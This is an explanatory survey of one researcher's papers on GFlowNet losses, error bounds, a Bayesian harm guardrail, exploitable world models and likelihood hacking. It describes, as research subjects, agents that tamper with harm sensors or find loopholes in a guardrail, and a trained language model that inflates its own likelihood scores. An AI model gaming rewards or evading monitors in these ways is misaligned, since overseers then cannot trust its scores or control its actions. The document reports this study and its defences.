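*f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, ICML 2026), which Whitammer did not co-write, repeated the digit experiment and found a weakness in trajectory balance. A perfect sampler would have produced 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 equally often, but the one trained with trajectory balance produced too many 0s and 6s. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies when the loss is zero on every path, because real training stops short of that. The outcome then depends on which errors the loss penalizes least. Trajectory balance behaves like reverse KL on the network's own samples, so it penalizes a bad image heavily but a missing kind of good image only lightly.

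Fawkes and Hartford therefore replaced the square in the loss with other functions. They proved that each of these losses corresponds to a particular measure of distance between distributions when the network learns from its own samples. They also proved that the correct network still minimises the loss when the samples come from elsewhere. Some of these losses are stricter, penalising missing kinds more heavily. On the grid task, networks trained with the stricter losses found all four corners sooner than those trained with trajectory balance, while a network trained with a more lenient loss got stuck at the first corner it found. With the digits, starting with a strict loss and gradually making it more lenient gave the best compromise between reward and variety.

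The same squared loss is also used to train large language models. Fawkes and Hartford write that the developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2, two large Chinese models, used a version of it in reinforcement learning. The loss suits reinforcement learning because maximising reward with a KL penalty amounts to sampling each answer in proportion to its original probability times an exponential of its reward. Since the loss works with old samples, one set of machines can generate answers while another updates the model. Fawkes and Hartford trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on answers that were 50 updates out of date. A carefully tuned version of PPO gave inconsistent results under the same delay.

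### What a small loss guarantees

Training never brings the loss to exactly zero, so it is important to know what a small loss guarantees. Early bounds depended on the worst error over all possible sequences, and *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes them as often impractical for that reason. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved a bound that uses the average loss instead. For trajectory balance, if δ is half the average squared loss, the KL divergences in both directions between the network's distribution and the target add up to at most

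2 × √(2Cδ)

Here C measures how underrepresented the sequences on which the network is wrong are in the training samples. If δ is 0.0002, the bound is 0.04 when C is 1 and 0.4 when C is 100. If some of those sequences never appear in training, C is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

This can happen with the pairs ab and ac. If training only includes sequences that end in ab, the network can learn Z = 3, start with a or b equally often, and always finish with ab. Both sides of the balance condition then equal 1.5 for every training sequence, so the training loss is zero, but the network never produces ac.

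Hu, Chen and colleagues also proved that, under further conditions, the bound on the expected error falls toward a floor that depends on what the network can represent. The part of the bound above the floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training steps, so four times as many steps halve it. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether real neural networks meet these conditions.

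In the grid and five-variable graph benchmarks, researchers knew the right answer and could count what a sampler had missed. On an unfamiliar target, nobody knows the right answer, and C can't be measured because it depends on where the errors are. A sampler could produce excellent, varied molecules and still miss a family of better ones. Good results on known targets are a reason to try the method on a new one, but they don't show that its output there is correct.

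### The "AI mathematician"

In the essay *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Yoshua Bengio and Whitammer (2024) considered the search for interesting theorems, which has no list of right answers. They focused more on how a machine could choose which statements were worth proving than on how it could prove a given statement.

Their answer is compression. A good library of theorems is short, but many other true statements can be proved from it in a few steps. For example, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 are separate facts, but the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n² implies all of them and infinitely many more. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" doesn't compress them, because the result is as long as the hundred. Bengio and Whitammer also suggest that useful theorems tend to be surprising, because proving a statement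 that a system already rates as probably true adds little information.

A GFlowNet could then propose conjectures in proportion to how interesting they seem, so that the system explores many directions, not just the most promising one. A separate prover would attempt them, using lemmas as intermediate goals. Calculating the compression exactly would take far too much computation, since it involves every provable statement, so the essay proposes rough substitutes, such as how often later proofs use a theorem. It also suggests testing whether the system can guess which statements are provable in a hidden part of a library of formal proofs, but it reports no experiments.

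By late 2026 AI had solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, so the essay's introduction, which presents mathematical reasoning as something that AI lacks, is out of date. These results don't test the essay's main hypothesis, that a machine can use compression to decide what to ask, because human mathematicians had posed the problems and decided that they mattered. The idea still has followers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) cites the essay along with a 2026 paper by Aksenov and colleagues that models mathematics as compression.

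## Proofs and experiments on harm from AI systems

Developers usually look for dangerous behaviour in an AI system by testing it, but passing a test is little evidence of how the system will behave in situations that nobody thought to test. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a check, called a *guardrail*, that would run every time the system is about to act. The guardrail estimates the probability that the action will do harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. Whitammer is one of the paper's three joint first authors, and it appeared in 2025 at UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty.

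### The most cautious plausible theory

In this work, a *theory* is a complete probabilistic hypothesis about how the observations arise. Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to spray a pesticide near a beehive, and harm means killing the bees. The robot has three theories about the pesticide, each with a posterior probability based on the robot's observations so far.

| Theory: the pesticide is | Posterior | Risk of harm | Posterior × risk |
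|---|---|---|---|
| nearly harmless | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| mildly toxic | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| highly toxic | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to 0.062, so the average risk is 6.2%. But if the pesticide is highly toxic, the true risk is 60%, almost ten times as high. The researchers wanted a figure that the true risk would rarely exceed, although nobody knows which theory is true. They therefore looked for the plausible theory that gives the highest risk. Using the highest risk under any theory, however far-fetched, would also meet their goal, but the robot would never move because nearly every action is dangerous under some theory.

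Their simpler rule is for independent data, where every observation comes from the same source and none affects the next. The rule picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and risk, and uses that theory's risk as the bound. Here that theory is "highly toxic", so the bound is 60%. Bengio and colleagues proved that after enough observations the true risk never exceeds this bound. By then the true theory has the highest posterior. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its posterior is no larger, so its risk can't be smaller.

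The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. If the posterior probability of "highly toxic" had been 0.02, its product would have been 0.012 and the rule would have picked "mildly toxic". The bound would then have been 10% even if the pesticide were highly toxic.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because what it does now affects what it sees next. For this case, the researchers consider the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. With α at 0.1, they keep "mildly toxic", because 0.25 is more than a tenth of 0.95, but drop "highly toxic", because 0.05 is less than a tenth of 1. The bound is the highest risk under the remaining theories, which is 10%. With α at 0.04, they also keep "highly toxic", and the bound rises to 60%. A guardrail that rejects any action with a risk above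 20% would therefore let the robot spray with α at 0.1 but not with α at 0.04.

The guarantee for this rule holds because evidence rarely turns strongly against a true theory. The number 1 divided by the true theory's posterior can't grow on average, like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. Such a gambler has at most a one in five chance of ever multiplying the money by five, so the true theory's posterior has at most a one in five chance of ever falling to a fifth of its starting value.

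Suppose the true theory had a prior probability of 0.5. Its posterior stays above 0.1 (20% of the prior) forever with probability at least 80%, and above 0.04 (8% of the prior) with probability at least 92%. A theory with a posterior above α is always kept, because the running total never exceeds 1. The bound therefore holds at every step and for every action with probability at least 80% when α is 0.1, and at least 92% when α is 0.04.

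Both results assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. A coin is fair, but the only theories on the list are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. However long you toss it, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

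### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested the guardrails in a game small enough to compute every posterior exactly. The game was a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The agent had ten actions and could see which of ten features each action had, but not which features were rewarded. Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of rewarded features was a candidate theory, and all were equally probable at the start. An action's average reward was the number of rewarded features it had, and each actual reward varied randomly around that average.

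If a single reward went above a threshold, the bandit exploded and the game ended. The threshold was roughly the expected average reward of the best action, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. The researchers had in mind cases where a user's profits conflict with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

They compared four guardrails. Two used the rules above, one of which was meant for independent data, although the data here were not independent. A third used the average risk, and the fourth used the true theory, which would not be available in practice.

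Even the cheating guardrail needed a low limit on risk to prevent nearly all explosions. With a limit of 10% per action, explosions were common because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The average-risk guardrail also prevented explosions at low limits. At higher limits it allowed many, and the agent generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

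With the rule for dependent data, α determined how cautious the guardrail was. When α was close to 1, the guardrail considered few theories besides the most probable one and rejected few actions. The agent exploded often but earned more, up to the point where early explosions cut too many games short. When α was close to 0, the guardrail considered so many theories that it rejected almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. At intermediate values, the results resembled those for the average risk, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the rule for dependent data with a low α.

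So the experiment gives little reason to prefer the new rule to a simple average, except for its guarantee, which was hard to get here. Since the true theory had a prior of 1/1,024, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. That is informative only if α is below 1/1,024, or about 0.001, and it reaches 95% only when α is about 0.00005 or less. The agent seems to have hardly acted at values so close to 0. A real system would have far more than 1,024 theories, which would probably make the problem worse unless the prior favoured the true one.

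The bound held more often than the theorem guaranteed, but this high success rate came from less dangerous actions. At large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail might be far too cautious. Some simple theory can fit any amount of data and still imply that a harmless action is harmful. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, so that the agent's data would count against such theories. They do not yet have a bound on how much the caution would limit the agent.

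No real system can list all its theories and compute their posteriors, either. In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a co-author agreed that getting the oracle is the hard part and described the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs", which is less than a formal proof of safety. The paper proposes amortised inference, with one trained network to propose theories and a similar one to search for cautious ones. It also suggests working with partial theories, much as people tell themselves short stories about what could go wrong.

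A trained network can easily miss the theory the guardrail needs most, an improbable one that predicts disaster. Bengio, in a post that the co-author reprinted, replies that a network's estimates can approach the true posteriors as computing power grows, so more powerful machines might be safer. That claim about the limit doesn't tell a user how wrong today's network is. The paper leaves open how to correct for the error and raises the possibility that the agent proposing the actions could learn to find loopholes in the network's estimates.

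A subtler problem is that an agent could tamper with the sensors that record harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record it. While the sensors work, the two theories make identical predictions, so data cannot favour either one. An agent that disabled the sensors would do well under the second theory. The researchers reply that with a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories on its list. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. After a successful attempt, though, the data would start to count against the true theory.

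*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique from outside the group, asks more generally whether anyone can enforce the assumptions behind such a guarantee without first assuming what it was supposed to establish. Nobody has shown how to do this in an open-ended environment for the requirement that the truth be on the list.

### Planning with a flawed world model

The guardrail consults many theories, whereas many systems that plan ahead rely on a single *world model*, which predicts how the environment responds to actions. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) studied how such models can go wrong. Suppose a delivery robot's model treats ice as ordinary ground. In the model, cutting across a frozen pond is better than going round it, but in reality going round is better. The researchers call a model *exploitable* if at least one policy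 (a rule for choosing actions) is better than another in the model but worse in reality. They adapted the definition from earlier work on reward hacking, where the flaw is in the reward rather than the model.

They proved that exploitable pairs are unavoidable whenever the set of available policies includes some policy together with all slight adjustments to its action probabilities. The only exceptions are when all the policies rank in exactly the same order in the model as in reality, or when every policy is equally good in reality or in the model.

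This can be seen by picturing the policies as points on a map, with expected reward as height. At each point, the steepest direction uphill may differ between reality and the model. If it is north in reality and north-east in the model, a short step mostly west and slightly north goes uphill in reality but downhill in the model, so the model ranks the two ends of the step in the wrong order. Such a step always exists unless the two directions coincide. If they coincide everywhere, the two rankings are the same, though this is harder to prove.

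It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly the best, or only policies that almost always choose the same action in the same situation, because each of these sets still contains small adjustments in every direction. With a finite list of policies, an imperfect reward that avoids hacking exists except in some degenerate cases. The researchers found a counterexample to the corresponding claim about world models, and they don't know which finite lists are safe.

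The theorem is less alarming than the word "exploitable" suggests. The two policies may differ by a trivial amount, and a planner might never choose either. The researchers therefore also asked when a model can avoid large mistakes, meaning pairs where reality prefers one policy by more than a tolerance ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as the planning horizon is at most

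H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here δ is the model's largest error. A δ of 0.01 means that the model's probability for any outcome of a single action is off by at most one percentage point. The horizon reflects how quickly the planner discounts later rewards. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 10/11, the weights add up to 11, so the horizon is 11 steps.

With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is 11 steps. The total reward is then at most 11, so a tolerance of 1 is fairly strict. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only to 101 steps. If the error stayed at 0.01 and the planner looked 100 steps ahead, the formula would rule out only mistakes larger than about 50, out of a possible total reward of 100.

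Bhamidipaty and colleagues proved that the formula is tight, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. The formula covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and requires the worst error over all of them, which is hard to determine when a model has learned from limited experience.

### Theories with inflated scores

Bayesian methods also depend on scoring each theory correctly, and a system that writes its own theories could learn to corrupt the scores. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026), which Whitammer co-wrote, demonstrated this with *probabilistic programs*, short programs that describe how some data might have arisen. The researchers trained a language model to write such programs and rewarded it when a program assigned a high probability to the observed data. The scores can be corrupted because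 the program's own code determines them.

Three coin tosses have eight possible results. A program that describes a fair coin gives each a probability of 1/8, and these add up to 1. If someone inserts a line that adds 10 to the logarithm of the reported probability, the program reports about 2,750 for every result, but it describes the coin no better than before. The researchers define *likelihood hacking* as when, for at least one setting of the program's inputs, the reported probabilities of all possible data don't add up to 1.

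They trained a model with 4 billion parameters in two runs of under 30 steps each, and programs of this kind appeared by the fifth step in both. The logarithm of a real probability over coin tosses can't be above 0, yet 64 of 17,522 working programs in one run and 42 of 17,042 in the other scored above 0. The exploit was still rare when training stopped. The construct that adds a bonus occurred in 4.6% and 3.6% of working programs, though the model's instructions helped by listing it among the constructs the model could use. In a separate check of seven untrained models, a rough classifier flagged fewer than 1% of programs for any exploit.

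The remedy is a restricted language in which a program must score each data point exactly once, using its probability under a proper distribution. The program can't add arbitrary terms to the score or add two distributions together without rescaling them. Karwowski and colleagues proved that no program in this language can hack its likelihood. The program's score is the probability of the first data point, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Each factor sums to 1 over the possible values of its data point, so the product sums to 1 over all possible datasets. The program with the best average score on new data is therefore the one closest to the true distribution, which is what the reward was meant to measure.

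The researchers built checkers for two widely used languages, PyMC and Stan. The PyMC checker rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted one legitimate program. The test was small, and the researchers had picked the exploits from the highest-scoring programs, which mostly used the same trick. They also ran a version of the Stan checks on 4,800 programs during 12 steps of training. The checks penalised eight programs, five of them only because a comment in the code mentioned the forbidden construct. These runs show that the checks can work during training, but not how many exploits they miss.

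Safety involves a tradeoff here too, because the forbidden constructs have legitimate uses. Of 1,163 Stan models the researchers collected from the web, 721 (62%) fit the safe language with at most minor changes. They project that two additions would raise this to 79.5%. The proof also doesn't cover numerical errors, which a program could still exploit.

### Stated views

Whitammer and their co-authors set out Whitammer's clearest published position on AI safety in the guardrail paper. The paper describes preventing misbehaviour in AI systems as an open problem that rapid progress makes harder. It argues that evaluations and governance measures can reduce risk but do not guarantee safety, even when no bad behaviour turns up. It does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

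On 15 April 2025 Whitammer spoke in Berkeley at a workshop on keeping superintelligent language models safe, held by the Simons Institute and IVADO, a Montréal research consortium. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* lists the talk as "Amortised Inference Meets LLMs: Algorithms and Implications for Faithful Knowledge Extraction". The title suggests the talk was technical, so speaking there isn't evidence of any particular view about AI risk.

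Whitammer may also have co-written an article about OpenAI's o1 model for The Conversation. Stuff (2024), which republished it that November, identifies its three authors only as two Edinburgh lecturers in natural language processing and a Chancellor's Fellow in the university's School of Informatics. The last description fits Whitammer but could also fit a colleague, so the article's opinions can't safely be attributed to them. The article objected that users could not inspect the model's reasoning, and it reported other researchers' concern about misuse by cyber-criminals. It also said that the 2024 versions of o1 still struggled with some mathematical problems that a capable 12-year-old could solve.
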